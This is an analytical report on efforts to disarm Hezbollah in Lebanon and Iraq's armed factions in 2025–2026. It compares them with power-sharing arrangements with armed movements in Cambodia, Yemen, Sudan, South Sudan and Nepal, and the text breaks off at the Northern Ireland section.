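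Hezbollah has sometimes stopped a search. On 23 January 2026, two weeks after the army declared the first phase complete, its men reportedly detained security personnel who wanted to inspect two vehicles in Beirut, and emptied the vehicles before letting the inspection go ahead. Long War Journal's *Reports* (2026) drew this account from several Lebanese outlets. The journal belongs to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that campaigns against Hezbollah. In October there were also reports that Hezbollah had warned the army not to raid its depots in Beirut's southern suburbs. The government has repeatedly indicated that it will not use the army to disarm Hezbollah by force.

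Still, enforcement had changed considerably since 2008, when an attempt to remove the security chief at Beirut airport helped set off fighting. By August 2025 the airport authorities had dismissed several employees linked to Hezbollah, according to ISW, without any comparable response. Hezbollah had moved weapons freely in parts of the country for decades, so stopping its truck at a checkpoint, keeping the cargo and holding the driver was new. The state had begun to make the weapons harder to move, but it had not begun to take away the stockpiles.

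### Who should go first

Hezbollah's leaders have said they will discuss their weapons, but only after Israel stops its attacks, leaves Lebanese territory and releases the prisoners it holds, and rebuilding begins. They would then discuss a national defence strategy in which the weapons would have some role. Al-Akhbar, a newspaper close to the party, defended this position in an article reprinted by Tayyar as *شاحنة ضهر البيدر* ("The Dahr al-Baydar truck"). It argued that the government is strict with the "resistance" to cover for its failure to make Israel withdraw or stop its attacks. In the same article, Hezbollah deputy Ibrahim al-Moussawi claimed a right of self-defence for as long as the army and the state are unable to resist Israel.

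The government also demands that Israel withdraw, but it does not accept Hezbollah's position that withdrawal must come before disarmament. Prime Minister Nawaf Salam has promised firm action against anyone who possesses, transports or uses weapons outside state control, and Justice Minister Adel Nassar called the work of disarming illegal groups "irreversible". But Deputy Prime Minister Tarek Mitri has argued that force cannot settle the question, and in practice ministers are waiting for Hezbollah to cooperate.

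The objection to a defence strategy is understandable, because earlier talks on one failed and a strategy that needs Hezbollah's consent would give Hezbollah back the veto it lost in cabinet. Hezbollah's demand for Israeli withdrawal is harder to dismiss, because its supporters live on or near the occupied land.

The June framework is meant to avoid the choice of who goes first by having both sides move gradually. This is sensible, since smaller concessions give either side less to gain by cheating. But the Lebanese government cannot promise Hezbollah that Israel will leave, or Israel that Hezbollah will disarm. If Hezbollah gives up weapons first, Israel may see less need to withdraw, and if Israel withdraws first, Hezbollah may keep its weapons, as it did in 2000.

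### Whether Israeli force helps

The order of events supports the view that weakening Hezbollah helped the state act against it. For 34 years after the militias disarmed, no Lebanese cabinet tried to disarm Hezbollah. One did so about eight months after the 2024 ceasefire, and a ban on its military activities followed the next attack. No Lebanese institution could have done the damage that made these decisions possible. Assad's fall in Syria also helped, and his opponents succeeded partly because Hezbollah was too weak to save him a second time.

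Critics of Israel's methods say that continued bombing and occupation after the decisions supported Hezbollah's main argument for its weapons, that the state could not protect the south. Israeli troops kept the Lebanese army out of places it was supposed to clear, so the army could not finish the first phase there. Each Lebanese measure against Hezbollah also became easier to portray as a service to Israel, an accusation Qassem made over the explosives case. To Shia voters, disarmament under fire looks more like surrender to an enemy than joining a common state, which matters to a government that needs their cooperation.

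The record offers only weak evidence of how Hezbollah behaves when Israel exerts less pressure. Israel left Lebanon in 2000, and Hezbollah found a new reason to stay armed. During 2025, Hezbollah let the Lebanese army clear most of the area south of the Litani while Israel was still bombing, which suggests that it can make some concessions under occupation. Hezbollah began the 2026 war because of Iran, so an earlier Israeli withdrawal might not have prevented it.

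The two arguments partly concern different stages. Defeat in 2024 weakened Hezbollah enough for its partners to govern without its consent, and the case that force helped is strong up to that point. By 2026 the government had the votes, but it lacked an army that could take Hezbollah's depots without risking a civil war, and some assurance that disarmed Shia towns would be safe. More bombing provides neither, and the war of 2026 left Israel occupying more of the land whose return is Hezbollah's first condition.

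## Iraq's attempt to bargain the factions' weapons under state control, 2025 to 2026

Ali al-Zaidi, who became prime minister of Iraq in May 2026, has tried to bargain the armed factions' weapons under state control, whereas Lebanon's cabinet ordered this by decree. He wants the factions to comply by 30 June 2027. In return he has offered posts in his government and a law that would secure the future of the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF). Several factions have accepted some version of this deal, but they and the government disagree about what was agreed. Kataib Hezbollah, the most powerful faction close to Iran, has refused.

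### The bill that Washington helped to stop

In 2025 the government of Zaidi's predecessor, Mohammed Shia al-Sudani, had also offered the PMF permanent legal status. It considered two drafts in turn, which press reports often confuse. *The Future of the Popular Mobilization Forces Law in Iraq* (2025), from NESA Center, an American defence institute, distinguishes them. The earlier draft covered retirement and benefits, and the government withdrew it after some parties tried to install commanders loyal to other militias. EUAA's *Armed Actors* lists compulsory retirement for senior commanders, which would have vacated many valuable posts, among the reforms proposed that March. The later draft would have expanded the PMF's organisation and authority, and Sunni and Kurdish parties opposed it.

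The United States objected to both. In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Sudani that any such law would "institutionalize Iranian influence and armed terrorist groups", according to Long War Journal's *US expresses concern over Iraqi legislation enshrining militias as independent security force* (2025). Sudani replied that the bill was part of a security reform programme that parliament had approved. By then Washington had also sent him a nine-point letter containing an ultimatum, sources told The New Region, an Erbil news site. A State Department spokesperson said that some of the groups had killed American personnel.

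Sudani's defence had some logic, since a fixed structure and a retirement age should make a force easier to command. But Iraqi governments had rarely enforced the clauses in such texts that took something away from commanders, and the Americans had good reason to expect the same again.

On 2 August 2025 the bill's supporters gathered 149 deputies, about 15 short of a quorum, according to the Washington Institute's *Threatened Militia Escalation Related to the PMF Draft Laws*. The first deputy speaker, Muhsin al-Mandalawi, published the names of the absent deputies and fined them. The government withdrew the bill later that month, as Mahmoud reported in *Iraqi government gives in to US pressure and withdraws bill* (2025).

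Accounts of why the government gave up on the PMF bill differ in emphasis. Abdulrahman al-Jazaeri, who commands a PMF brigade, blamed American financial power. "We cannot confront America," he said in Rudaw's *Passing PMF law without US consent could damage Iraq’s economy* (2025), because Iraq depends on oil and its oil revenues pass through the United States. ISW's *Iran Update August 19 2025* (2025) cites a source close to the Coordination Framework who described two camps, one willing to defy Washington and one afraid of American sanctions and air strikes. The New Arab's *Iraq pulls Popular Mobilisation Forces bill due to internal divisions, US pressure* (2025) gives equal weight to American pressure and to quarrels among the Shia parties, some of which disliked the control the bill would give the state. The failed quorum shows that the bill lacked votes before the government gave up on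 it, though some of the absentees may have stayed away because American diplomats had been lobbying senior politicians for weeks.

In September 2025 the United States added more factions to its terrorism list, including Harakat al-Nujaba and Kataib Sayyid al-Shuhada, and it later sanctioned people and organisations tied to Kataib Hezbollah, according to Long War Journal's *Iranian-backed Iraqi militias in spotlight after Secretary of State Rubio’s call*.

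### A deadline that moved

Zaidi's government took office with the defence and interior ministries and several other posts still empty. Its first deadline for bringing the factions' weapons under state control was 30 September 2026, when the American-led coalition against Islamic State was due to end its mission. In August, Zaidi asked officials to draft a law putting all weapons under state control (Mahmoud, *Iraqi PM seeks legal cover*, 2026).

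The deadline began to slip before it arrived. On 19 September Qasim al-Araji, the prime minister's security adviser, denied that the committee handling the weapons had a fixed deadline (Aldroubi, *No fixed deadline for militia disarmament committee, says Iraqi PM adviser*, 2026). On 30 September Kataib Hezbollah's military spokesman declared that the factions were "not bound by any timetable or agreement" (Naharnet, *Iran-backed Iraq factions say 'not bound by any timeline or agreement'*, 2026). On 1 October Zaidi announced a new deadline of 30 June 2027 and described the day as a "serious beginning" (Naharnet, *Iraqi PM sets June 30 deadline for pro-Iran factions to disarm*, 2026).

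On 12 November an aide to Iraq's prime minister said there was no deadline for disarming the militias in 2026 (Shehadi, 2026, *No deadline for disarming militias this year, says Iraqi Prime Minister's aide*). That is compatible with a June 2027 deadline and mostly confirms that the September deadline no longer applied. Some factions want the deadline to be the end of 2027 instead.

The government reasoned that the factions had used the presence of foreign troops as an excuse to keep their arsenals, and that the coalition's departure would remove that excuse, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iraqi PM Gives Pro-Iran Factions June 30 Deadline to Disarm* (2026). Baghdad should have been cautious about this reasoning, since Hezbollah stayed armed after Israel withdrew from Lebanon in 2000. Kataib Hezbollah's spokesman rejected the disarmament timetable at an event celebrating the coalition's withdrawal.

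### What the factions would get

Government posts are the most visible part of the bargain. On 15 October parliament approved Laith al-Khazali, a leader of Asaib Ahl al-Haq and the brother of its head, Qais al-Khazali, as one of three deputy prime ministers. The United States has listed both brothers as terrorists since 2020, according to Al-Monitor's *Iraq parliament approves remaining cabinet posts, PM deputies* (2026). Asaib Ahl al-Haq's party, Sadiqoun, also took the labour ministry. Kurdistan24's *Iraq Weapons Deal Claim Disputed* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the talks, reports that Baghdad had first asked Washington to drop its objection.

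Iraq's custom of apportionment might well have given Asaib Ahl al-Haq's party a ministry even without a promise to disarm. The promise may have mattered more as a way to overcome the American objection than as a trade of weapons for a ministry.

The PMF also stands to gain a more secure legal status. In late September, days before the first deadline ran out, Zaidi's cabinet approved a revised service and retirement bill and sent it to parliament. He has described the PMF as an inseparable part of the security system under the commander-in-chief, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate. Aldroubi (2026) reported in *Fears raised by critics as Iraqi government approves controversial PMF law* that critics feared the bill would make the PMF permanent. The bill is close to what Washington had opposed a year earlier, but Zaidi presents this one as part of an exchange for the factions' weapons.

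There is less evidence that safety from American strikes is a term of the deal. Some Framework politicians feared such strikes in 2025, and by November 2026 the United States was reportedly considering new attacks on Iran. The factions had joined earlier rounds of fighting, launching hundreds of drones and missiles at American targets and at energy sites in the Kurdistan Region. A faction that had given up its drones would have a better claim to be left alone. But Zaidi cannot guarantee its safety, because Washington decides whether to strike. Lebanon's government has the same problem when it asks Hezbollah to trust that Israel will withdraw.

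Zaidi is also bargaining under threat. In September the Trump administration warned him that it would suspend monthly dollar transfers to Iraq if the Iran-aligned groups did not disarm, Kurdistan24 reported. In early November this was still being described as a warning. The threat is powerful because it affects the whole government, but it is also clumsy, because a suspension would hurt teachers and pensioners more than the best-funded factions. The threat gives Zaidi an argument to use with his coalition partners, whose ministries also depend on that money.

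### Handing the weapons to the PMF

*Who Holds the Keys to Iraq's Popular Mobilization Forces?* (Taqi, 2026) cites Iraqi sources close to the government who said that the factions would hand their weapons only to the PMF's own commission. State control would ordinarily mean giving them to the army. The idea of using the commission instead reportedly came from Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, who visited Baghdad on 19 August. The government has not announced such an agreement, but Zaidi's military spokesman, Sabah al-Numan, confirmed that the weapons would go to the PMF for reorganisation. He defended this by saying that the PMF is a state security institution by law.

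He is right legally, but in practice the factions have been strongest inside the commission. Its chief of staff after 2020, Abu Fadak, came from Kataib Hezbollah. If a faction moves its rockets into a PMF depot that its own men guard, a prime minister is no better able to use them or to stop the faction from using them.

The factions could accept this arrangement because a transfer to the commission hardly changes what they could win by fighting, which largely avoids the commitment problem. For the same reason, the transfer does little to serve the purpose of disarmament.

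A state register of the factions' weapons has some merit as a first step. Registered weapons are harder to disown after an attack by an undeclared cell, and a prime minister could less easily claim not to know whose drone was used. Field commanders might also lose some independence to the commission, which they have resisted before. Both gains depend on a complete register, and a faction could hand over its old rockets and hide the new ones.

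### Who agreed to what

Zaidi has given the most hopeful account. He said on 5 October that three factions had handed over weapons and two more had agreed to do so. He gave roughly the same count in a state media interview late that month.

The Coordination Framework endorsed his timetable on 2 October. A month later a source in the alliance told Kurdistan24 that the sides had discussed only a few points and put nothing in writing. Nouri al-Maliki, the former prime minister and one of the Framework's leaders, has said that the factions will not disarm and that their weapons will only be regulated.

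Saud al-Saadi, who heads Kataib Hezbollah's bloc in parliament, disputed the Framework source's version. He said the Framework and the armed groups had reached an understanding that Zaidi had failed to sign, perhaps because Washington disapproved. Even this understanding was about regulating weapons rather than removing them.

On 7 November, Foreign Minister Fuad Hussein named Kataib Sayyid al-Shuhada among the factions that had agreed to a disarmament deal. The group denied having signed anything about its weapons. It said it had signed a "sovereignty agreement" with three other factions, the Framework parties and the prime minister, according to *Iraqi anti-terror group rejects foreign minister’s claims on disarmament deal* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

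One guess is that there was a signed text on sovereignty and separate terms on weapons that were unsigned or unwritten. That would make these accounts less contradictory, because Zaidi could count a faction as having agreed while the faction denied agreeing to disarm.

| Faction | The government's account | What the faction has said or done |
|---|---|---|
| Asaib Ahl al-Haq | Agreed to regulate its weapons | Consented to merge with the armed forces, according to Press TV; took posts in government |
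| Saraya al-Salam (Muqtada al-Sadr's militia) and Kataib al-Imam Ali | Possibly among the factions Zaidi counts | Consented to merge, according to Press TV |
| Kataib Sayyid al-Shuhada | Agreed to regulate its weapons | Gave conditional support on 1 October; in November denied signing anything about weapons |
| Harakat al-Nujaba | Still negotiating | Refuses "disarmament", "handover" and "restriction" |
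| Kataib Hezbollah | Still negotiating | Says no timetable binds it; has promised to keep its arsenal and add to it |

So many parties could sound as if they agreed because they all used the word "regulating." For Zaidi, regulating leads to only the security forces having weapons, while Maliki and Saadi mean that the factions keep their weapons under some agreed rules.

### The standoff at Jurf al-Sakhar

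In November Zaidi took a firmer approach. Kataib Hezbollah still ran Jurf al-Sakhar, the district it had taken from Islamic State in 2014, and the Sunni residents had never been able to return. Government investigators reported illegal refineries there and holes in the oil pipelines. Officials valued the stolen oil at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iraqi Security Forces to Deploy in Jurf al-Sakhar, Security Officials Say* (2026). Kataib Hezbollah replied that the refineries supplied fuel for its vehicles and generators, and that the accusation was meant to make it disarm.

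On Monday 16 November Zaidi ordered the armed forces into the district and gave the faction until Friday to leave (Naharnet, *Iraq orders army to enter stronghold of Iran-backed group*, 2026). Abu Taleb al-Saidi, a Kataib Hezbollah commander, said this would not happen, "not even over our dead bodies" (Naharnet, *Iraq's Kataeb Hezbollah refuses to withdraw from its stronghold near Baghdad*, 2026). Esmail Qaani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force, reportedly came to Baghdad to prevent a battle. Kataib Hezbollah confirmed that its leader had met him, along with Hadi al-Amiri of Badr and the PMF's chairman, Falih al-Fayyadh.

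Under a compromise reached on Thursday, Zaidi created a headquarters for the district under a Federal Police general, with one deputy for the army and another for the PMF. Kurdistan24's *Kataib Hezbollah Says Group's Legitimacy Cannot Be Revoked* (2026) lists its units as one army brigade, one Federal Police brigade, two PMF brigades and a battalion of Energy Police to guard the pipelines. The PMF contingent would include some Kataib Hezbollah fighters, according to Naharnet's *Iraqi government and militia reach compromise on group's stronghold* (2026). So even under the official plan, part of the force that Zaidi had told to leave would stay as part of its replacement.

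On Friday 20 November the troops deployed without a fight. Security sources announced that the first phase of the handover was complete, according to Goldberg (2026), in *Iraq reclaims positions from Iran-backed Kataib Hezbollah militia*, and officials promised to reopen roads and bring the displaced families home. "We are not fighting a battle," Zaidi told the soldiers. He described his approach as containing the factions rather than excluding them. How far Kataib Hezbollah had withdrawn was still unclear, according to Aldroubi (2026), in *Iraqi government's control of Jurf Al Sakhar marks rare success*.

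Five days later, Kurdistan24's *Hezbollah Fighters Stay Put in Jurf al-Sakhar* (2026) cited sources saying that Kataib Hezbollah had hardly withdrawn. The faction still held the centre of the district and several surrounding areas, which government troops had not entered. The army had deployed only on the north-western side, towards Anbar province. The Federal Police had replaced one of their brigades with two others in positions they already held. More than 2,100 fighters whom Kataib Hezbollah used to pay had joined the PMF payroll through its 72nd and 79th Brigades and were staying in place. One source described this as part of an understanding between Zaidi, Qaani and the armed groups.

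All of these sources were anonymous, and Kurdistan24 broadcasts from a region whose leaders were quarrelling with Zaidi that month. But a named witness has since supported the main point. On 4 December Ayad al-Janabi, who represents the displaced people of Jurf al-Sakhar, told Rudaw that Kataib Hezbollah still held their home areas and that security vetting for their return had begun. That day Zaidi ordered the return of all displaced Iraqis, then launched the programme in Al-Awja, Saddam Hussein's birthplace, according to Arab News' *Al-Zaidi launches a program to return displaced people* (2026).

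The state still won a partial concession from Kataib Hezbollah. Rudaw reported that state security forces entered the district for the first time in 12 years. If the Energy Police really control the pipeline, the faction also loses off-budget income. In 2020 it had forced a prime minister to hand over its arrested members. This time Zaidi gave it an ultimatum, although he had to let Iran help arrange the concession.

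### New command or new labels

Iraqi governments have renamed and re-registered these brigades before, so announcements are weak evidence of state control. A better test is whether a prime minister can impose decisions on a faction's brigade that the faction's leader opposes.

| What to check | A real change of command | Only new labels | What was known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | The prime minister replaces a brigade's commander with an outsider, and the brigade obeys | The same commanders get new titles | A police general heads the Jurf al-Sakhar headquarters, but the faction's fighters reportedly hold the centre |
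| Depots | Officers from outside the factions hold the keys | The weapons stay under the same guards | Weapons are to go to the PMF's commission |
| Inventories | Outsiders count the weapons by type and check the count later | Officials count the factions that have agreed | Zaidi's tally was of factions |
| Pay | The government can stop a disobedient unit's salaries | More of the same men join the payroll | At least 2,100 Kataib Hezbollah fighters reportedly joined it |
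| Courts | Ordinary judges try PMF members | The PMF's own judges take over the case | Zaidi dismissed nine officials and commanders over the alleged smuggling |

Depots and inventories matter most for disarmament, and outside inspectors have been relied on to check them elsewhere, as in Northern Ireland. The courts mostly determine whether anyone outside the PMF can punish its members. A trial over the oil at Jurf al-Sakhar would be a good test of this, because the PMF's own judges released the suspects in 2020 and 2021.

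Parliament could write several of these tests into the PMF bill. Amendments under discussion in November would put the brigades under a unified military command, stop them from rivalling the army in weapons, move their bases out of the big cities and cut the ties between factions and parties. They would also reduce the privileges of faction leaders and regiment commanders. Harakat al-Nujaba rejected all of them, according to Rudaw's *Iran-aligned Iraqi armed faction rejects amendment to parliamentary law*, and demanded a law that gave PMF members equal status with the other security forces. Its anger suggests that the factions would lose something under the amendments. A law would not be enough, though, because a 2019 order required much the same separation of factions from parties and the commanders kept their positions.

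### Whether to pay for disarmament

Kurdistan24 reports that Zaidi has argued other factions may disarm if they see Asaib Ahl al-Haq rewarded for agreeing to do so. There is a reasonable case for such rewards. Nobody in Baghdad can take the weapons by force without risking a war among Shia parties, so the alternative to rewarding the factions may be to leave them armed. A party with a deputy prime minister and a ministry also has more to lose if the dollars stop. A faction that really disarmed while Kataib Hezbollah stayed armed would need the state's protection, which would give it an interest in a stronger army.

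One objection is that rewarding factions for giving up weapons encourages any group that has them to hold out for a reward. Deputy Prime Minister Mohammed Ali Tamim has said that some armed groups made senior executive posts a condition for disarming. A faction that expects a better offer, or another change to the deadline, does better by waiting. It would also be harder for Zaidi to take back the posts than for the factions to take back their weapons. The constitution requires parliament's consent to dismiss a minister, and the factions' allies have many of the votes, while weapons in a PMF depot could be back with a faction overnight.

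The record so far slightly supports the objection. Zaidi's count was five factions both before Laith al-Khazali's appointment and after it, so the reward had attracted no new ones within a couple of weeks. In November one group that his foreign minister had counted as agreeing denied that it had agreed. If the reports from Jurf al-Sakhar are right, Kataib Hezbollah got salaries for 2,100 men after refusing to disarm, so the other factions can see that refusal is also rewarded. However, a few weeks is a short trial, and fear of a new war between the United States and Iran gave every faction close to Tehran a separate reason to keep its weapons. Kataib Hezbollah was reportedly moving equipment to western Anbar and Karbala in case war began.

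The concessions would be easier to defend if the factions had to give up weapons first. Zaidi could have tied each post or budget line to a depot that army officers had emptied and counted, so that a faction that stopped halfway would get only half of what it was promised. Powell's model also favours small steps of this kind. Asaib Ahl al-Haq has taken its posts and is still asking for more. According to the Iraqi news site Akhbaar, on 3 December Qais al-Khazali told parliament's first deputy speaker to press for the PMF service and retirement law, which had still not passed, and to get 4,343 wounded fighters into the 2027 budget and back onto the PMF's staff. The wounded men had been holding a sit-in and may well deserve the money. If parliament agrees, it will have granted another of the factions' main requests about seven months before the weapons are due.

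## Other countries where a partner in government kept its own army

Other places besides Lebanon and Iraq have given high office to a movement with its own army. In Cambodia, Yemen, Sudan and South Sudan, the arrangement ended in a takeover or war within about four years. In Nepal and Northern Ireland, the armed side gave up its army or its weapons, but only after six or seven years and several missed deadlines.

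| Country | Formal shares | Who held which forces | What shifted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, 1993–97 | Two prime ministers, with the ministries split between their parties | Hun Sen's party had most of the army and police, and both prime ministers had private units | Khmer Rouge rebels began to defect, and both men tried to recruit them | Hun Sen overthrew his partner |
| Yemen, 2014–15 | Advisers to the president and a say in choosing the cabinet for the Houthis, a northern rebel movement | The Houthis held the capital, and the army was divided | The Houthis had taken the capital before they signed | Takeover, then war |
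| Sudan, 2019–23 | Deputy leadership of the ruling council for the head of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) | The army and the RSF had separate commands | A plan to merge the RSF into the army | War |
| South Sudan, 2015–16 | 53 per cent of ministries for the president's side, 33 per cent for the armed opposition and 14 per cent for others | Each side had its own army, with troops in the capital | The opposition's leader returned to the capital with his troops | Fighting, and the leader's flight |
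| Nepal, 2006–12 | 83 of 330 seats in an interim parliament for the Maoists, and later cabinet posts | Maoist fighters lived in camps and the state's army stayed in barracks | The Maoists came first in an election | A few fighters joined the army and most took cash |
| Northern Ireland, 1998–2005 | Ministries in proportion to seats, and votes that needed support from both communities | The Irish Republican Army (IRA), linked to the party Sinn Féin, kept its arsenal | Sinn Féin gained votes, and the IRA's weapons became a growing political burden | The IRA destroyed its weapons |

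### Cambodia: an election loser with the larger army

The United Nations ran Cambodia's election of May 1993, after more than two decades of war. The royalist party FUNCINPEC won 58 of the 120 seats. The Cambodian People's Party (CPP), whose leaders Vietnam had installed in 1979, won 51, but it still controlled most of the army, the police and the provinces. The CPP used its military strength to force FUNCINPEC to share power (*Was Cambodia Ever Really a Democracy*, The Diplomat, 2019). Prince Norodom Ranariddh of FUNCINPEC became first prime minister and Hun Sen of the CPP second prime minister.

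This gave the CPP more than it had won at the polls, though arguably less than it could have taken by force. The two men had fallen out by March 1996. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1998* (1998), both sides spent more than a year building up private armies, police units and bodyguards, and Hun Sen's security force reached at least 1,500 men. In February 1997 their soldiers fought each other in Battambang province, and as many as 20 reportedly died.

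The balance between them became less certain when the Khmer Rouge, the communist rebels who had ruled Cambodia in the 1970s, started to break up, leaving a few thousand experienced fighters for either prime minister to try to recruit. One of the rebels' leaders, Ieng Sary, defected with his followers in mid-1996, in a deal that was mostly Hun Sen's work. An Asian diplomat quoted in The Cambodia Daily's *A Look Back at the Buildup and Explanations Behind the Fighting* thought this success pushed Ranariddh to court the remaining hard-liners.

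Human Rights Watch's *Background to the Coup* cites exiled FUNCINPEC deputies who said that Hun Sen first tried to split their party, in April 1997, but that the dissidents could not collect enough signatures to remove Ranariddh. On 5 and 6 July his forces surrounded FUNCINPEC's garrisons and demanded their weapons. The fighting killed at least 58 people, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Cease Fire*, and Hun Sen's soldiers then hunted down and murdered Ranariddh's supporters.

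Hun Sen said he acted because Ranariddh had been bringing Khmer Rouge hard-liners into the capital. According to The Cambodia Daily, analysts, diplomats and human rights workers agreed that no compelling evidence of this had emerged. He may still have feared that Ranariddh would get stronger, which is the motive to strike first in Fearon's account of preventive war, or he may simply have wanted his rival gone before the election due in 1998. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia July 1997 Shock and Aftermath* (2007) concludes that this was Hun Sen's coup rather than his party's, which fits Powell's point that a leader can gain from a fight that the party as a whole might have avoided.

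Hun Sen kept the system of two prime ministers but replaced Ranariddh with Ung Huot, FUNCINPEC's foreign minister. According to *Summary and Recommendations*, a report written before the next election, China fully supported Hun Sen, while the Association of Southeast Asian Nations put off Cambodia's membership but in effect accepted Ung Huot.

### Yemen: a deal signed after the capital had fallen

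Yemen's Houthis fought six rounds of war with the government between 2004 and 2010. They took part in the national dialogue after the 2011 uprising but rejected its plan to divide Yemen into six regions, which would have left their home area without a coast. In September 2014, after a cut in fuel subsidies set off protests, their fighters entered Sanaa, the capital. Army units loyal to Ali Abdullah Saleh, the president forced out by the uprising, stood aside or helped them.

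The Houthis signed the Peace and National Partnership Agreement with President Abd Rabbuh Mansur Hadi and the main parties on 21 September, the day they took Sanaa. Under the agreement, Hadi would appoint Houthi advisers, consult the movement on a new cabinet and lower fuel prices. A security annex required the Houthis to withdraw their fighters from the city. They refused to sign the annex until 27 September and never carried it out.

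The Houthis thus got what they were promised at once, while the government had to wait for fighters to leave the city and nobody could force them out. In January 2015 the Houthis abducted Hadi's chief of staff, who was about to present a draft constitution based on the six regions, and then seized the presidential palace. Hadi resigned, escaped to Aden and withdrew his resignation. In March a Saudi-led coalition began bombing the Houthis.

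Hezbollah withdrew from west Beirut in 2008 rather than try to govern. In Yemen, the Houthis were allied with former president Saleh, whose party and officers still ran much of the state. His help may have made a takeover look more practical than it was. The Houthis dissolved parliament in February 2015 but never won control of the whole country, and they killed Saleh in 2017 when he turned against them.

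### Sudan: two years or ten

The RSF grew out of militias that Sudan's government had armed to fight rebels in Darfur. President Omar al-Bashir organised them into a single force in 2013, partly to protect himself from his own army, and a January 2017 law made it part of the state's forces. Iraq's parliament had passed a similar law for the PMF two months earlier. The RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, had his own income from gold mines and from hiring out fighters for the war in Yemen. By 2023 he had perhaps 100,000 men.

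Dagalo helped the generals depose Bashir in April 2019. He became deputy head of the Sovereign Council, under the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and in October 2021 the two men pushed out the civilians who had shared power with them. Under pressure from protests and foreign governments, they signed a framework agreement in December 2022 to restore civilian rule and merge the RSF into the army. The army wanted to complete the merger in two years and the RSF wanted ten. In the meantime, Burhan's officers wanted the RSF to answer to the army's chief, while Dagalo wanted it to answer to a civilian head of state.

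In Powell's model, the length of the timetable mattered so much because it determined how fast the RSF would weaken. Suppose the merger would eventually reduce the RSF's chance of winning a fight by 60 percentage points. If that loss were spread evenly over two years, it would be 30 points a year, more than the 25 that Powell's condition allows if a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize. Over ten years, it would be six points a year, well below the limit.

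The army had a reasonable objection to a ten-year merger. An RSF that kept its gold, recruits and foreign backers for a decade might grow faster than the merger shrank it, and could still be a separate army after one or two elections. Each commander could see the other's preferred timetable as a dangerous shift in power. In April 2023 the RSF moved troops near an air base at Merowe, and on 15 April the two forces began fighting in Khartoum. Each blamed the other. The war has driven more than ten million people from their homes. Foreign mediators had pressed for a signature by early April, but they had no troops in Sudan to protect whichever side gave up its advantage first.

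Sudan's earlier integration of armed groups shows another danger. *Military Power-Sharing and Inclusion in Peace Processes* (Bell, Gluckstein and colleagues, 2018) notes that the 2005 peace agreement recognised two armed groups when more than 24 existed. The others then increased their violence to win places in the national army.

### South Sudan: two armies in one capital

South Sudan became independent in 2011 and was in a civil war by December 2013. *Civil–Military Relations and Civil War Recurrence* traces the war's start to a split between factions of the newly restructured army. Most of the rebels followed Riek Machar, whom President Salva Kiir had dismissed as vice president. In August 2015 the two sides agreed that Machar would return as first vice president, with a third of the ministries, and that they would unify their forces within 18 months.

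Machar did not trust Kiir's army to protect him, so the security terms allowed him to bring about 1,370 of his own soldiers to Juba, the capital. Most government troops were supposed to move at least 25 kilometres from the city, but many stayed. When Machar returned in April 2016, each side had armed men near the other's leader, and neither could be sure the other would not attack first. After a shooting at a checkpoint, the fighting spread to the presidential palace on 8 July while both leaders were inside. Hundreds of people died within days, and Machar fled the country. Kiir then gave the vice presidency to Taban Deng Gai, Machar's former chief negotiator, so the opposition formally kept its share of power but the winner chose who held it, as in Cambodia.

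A second agreement in 2018 called for 83,000 unified troops. The first of them graduated in August 2022, more than three years late, and many then waited without pay or weapons. In March 2025 a militia overran an army base at Nasir, in the north-east. The government blamed Machar, who was again first vice president, detained him and put him on trial for murder and treason. In November 2026, at the trial's 129th session, he testified that he had repeatedly urged the government to send unified forces to Nasir before the clashes (Chang 2026, *Machar tells special court he pushed for deployment of unified forces*). Machar has an obvious interest in saying so, but a mixed garrison might have alarmed local people less than Kiir's troops did.

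Integration has gone further with groups that left Machar. Xinhua reported in *South Sudan begins integration of opposition militia forces* (2026) that in September 2026 the army ordered fighters of the Agwelek militia, which had broken with him, to report to assembly points. The government had signed its deal with the militia in January 2022. The militia's leader, Johnson Olony, still commands it and is the army's assistant chief for disarmament.

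South Sudan's first election since independence is due this month. Africa Intelligence gives the date as 22 December and says only a scaled-down vote may be possible (*New obstacles arise on road to first post-independence elections*, 2026). Fabricius gives 26 December (*Ramaphosa acknowledges 'tremendous work' ahead as AU supports South Sudan elections*, 2026). An analysis from the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria recommends focusing on saving the peace deal instead of the election (*Credible Elections Are No Longer Possible in South Sudan*, allAfrica, 2026).

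### Nepal: locked containers and a slow exit

Nepal's Maoists fought the monarchy for ten years. By 2006 they controlled much of the countryside but could not take Kathmandu, and the army could not defeat them. In November 2006 they signed a peace agreement with the main parliamentary parties. Under the agreement, the Maoist fighters would move into seven main camps and 21 smaller ones, and the state's army would stay in its barracks.

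In Nepal, a United Nations mission monitored the weapons of both the Maoists and the army. It registered about 3,500 Maoist weapons and locked them in containers at the camps. The Maoists kept the keys, but the UN monitored the containers with cameras and alarms. The army locked up the same number of its own weapons under similar rules. More than 30,000 people registered as Maoist fighters, and UN staff accepted 19,602 as genuine after interviews.

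The arrangement let either side go back on the deal if the other cheated, but not secretly. Nepal's Maoists entered the interim parliament in January 2007, as registration of their fighters and weapons was starting, and joined the cabinet in April, once their weapons were stored in containers. They won the most seats in the April 2008 election, and the newly elected assembly abolished the monarchy in May. Their leader, Prachanda, became prime minister in August and led the government for nine months while his own army remained in the camps.

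The parties took four more years to settle what to do with that army. Senior officers in the national army did not want thousands of indoctrinated Maoists in their ranks, and Prachanda resigned in May 2009 after failing to dismiss the national army's chief. Civil War Paths' *Power-sharing and the risks of coups in post-conflict settings* discusses Nepal in explaining how a state's own military can obstruct a peace deal by delaying reforms or pressing politicians to weaken them. In November 2011 the parties agreed that the national army would take up to 6,500 fighters and that the rest could leave with 500,000 to 800,000 rupees each, roughly $6,000 to $10,000. The national army took over the camps in April 2012. Only about 1,400 fighters eventually joined it, and most of the others took the cash.

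The UN's count of Maoist fighters was inaccurate. In a speech recorded in 2008, Prachanda told his fighters that they had numbered only 7,000 to 8,000 before the peace and that he had inflated the figure. The process worked anyway, perhaps because the rival parties cared more about whether the known weapons stayed in the containers than about how many recruits had joined the camps late. The Maoists also had much less use for an army by 2012 than in 2006, because they had got the republic they wanted and were leading the government again.

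### Northern Ireland: weapons destroyed before witnesses

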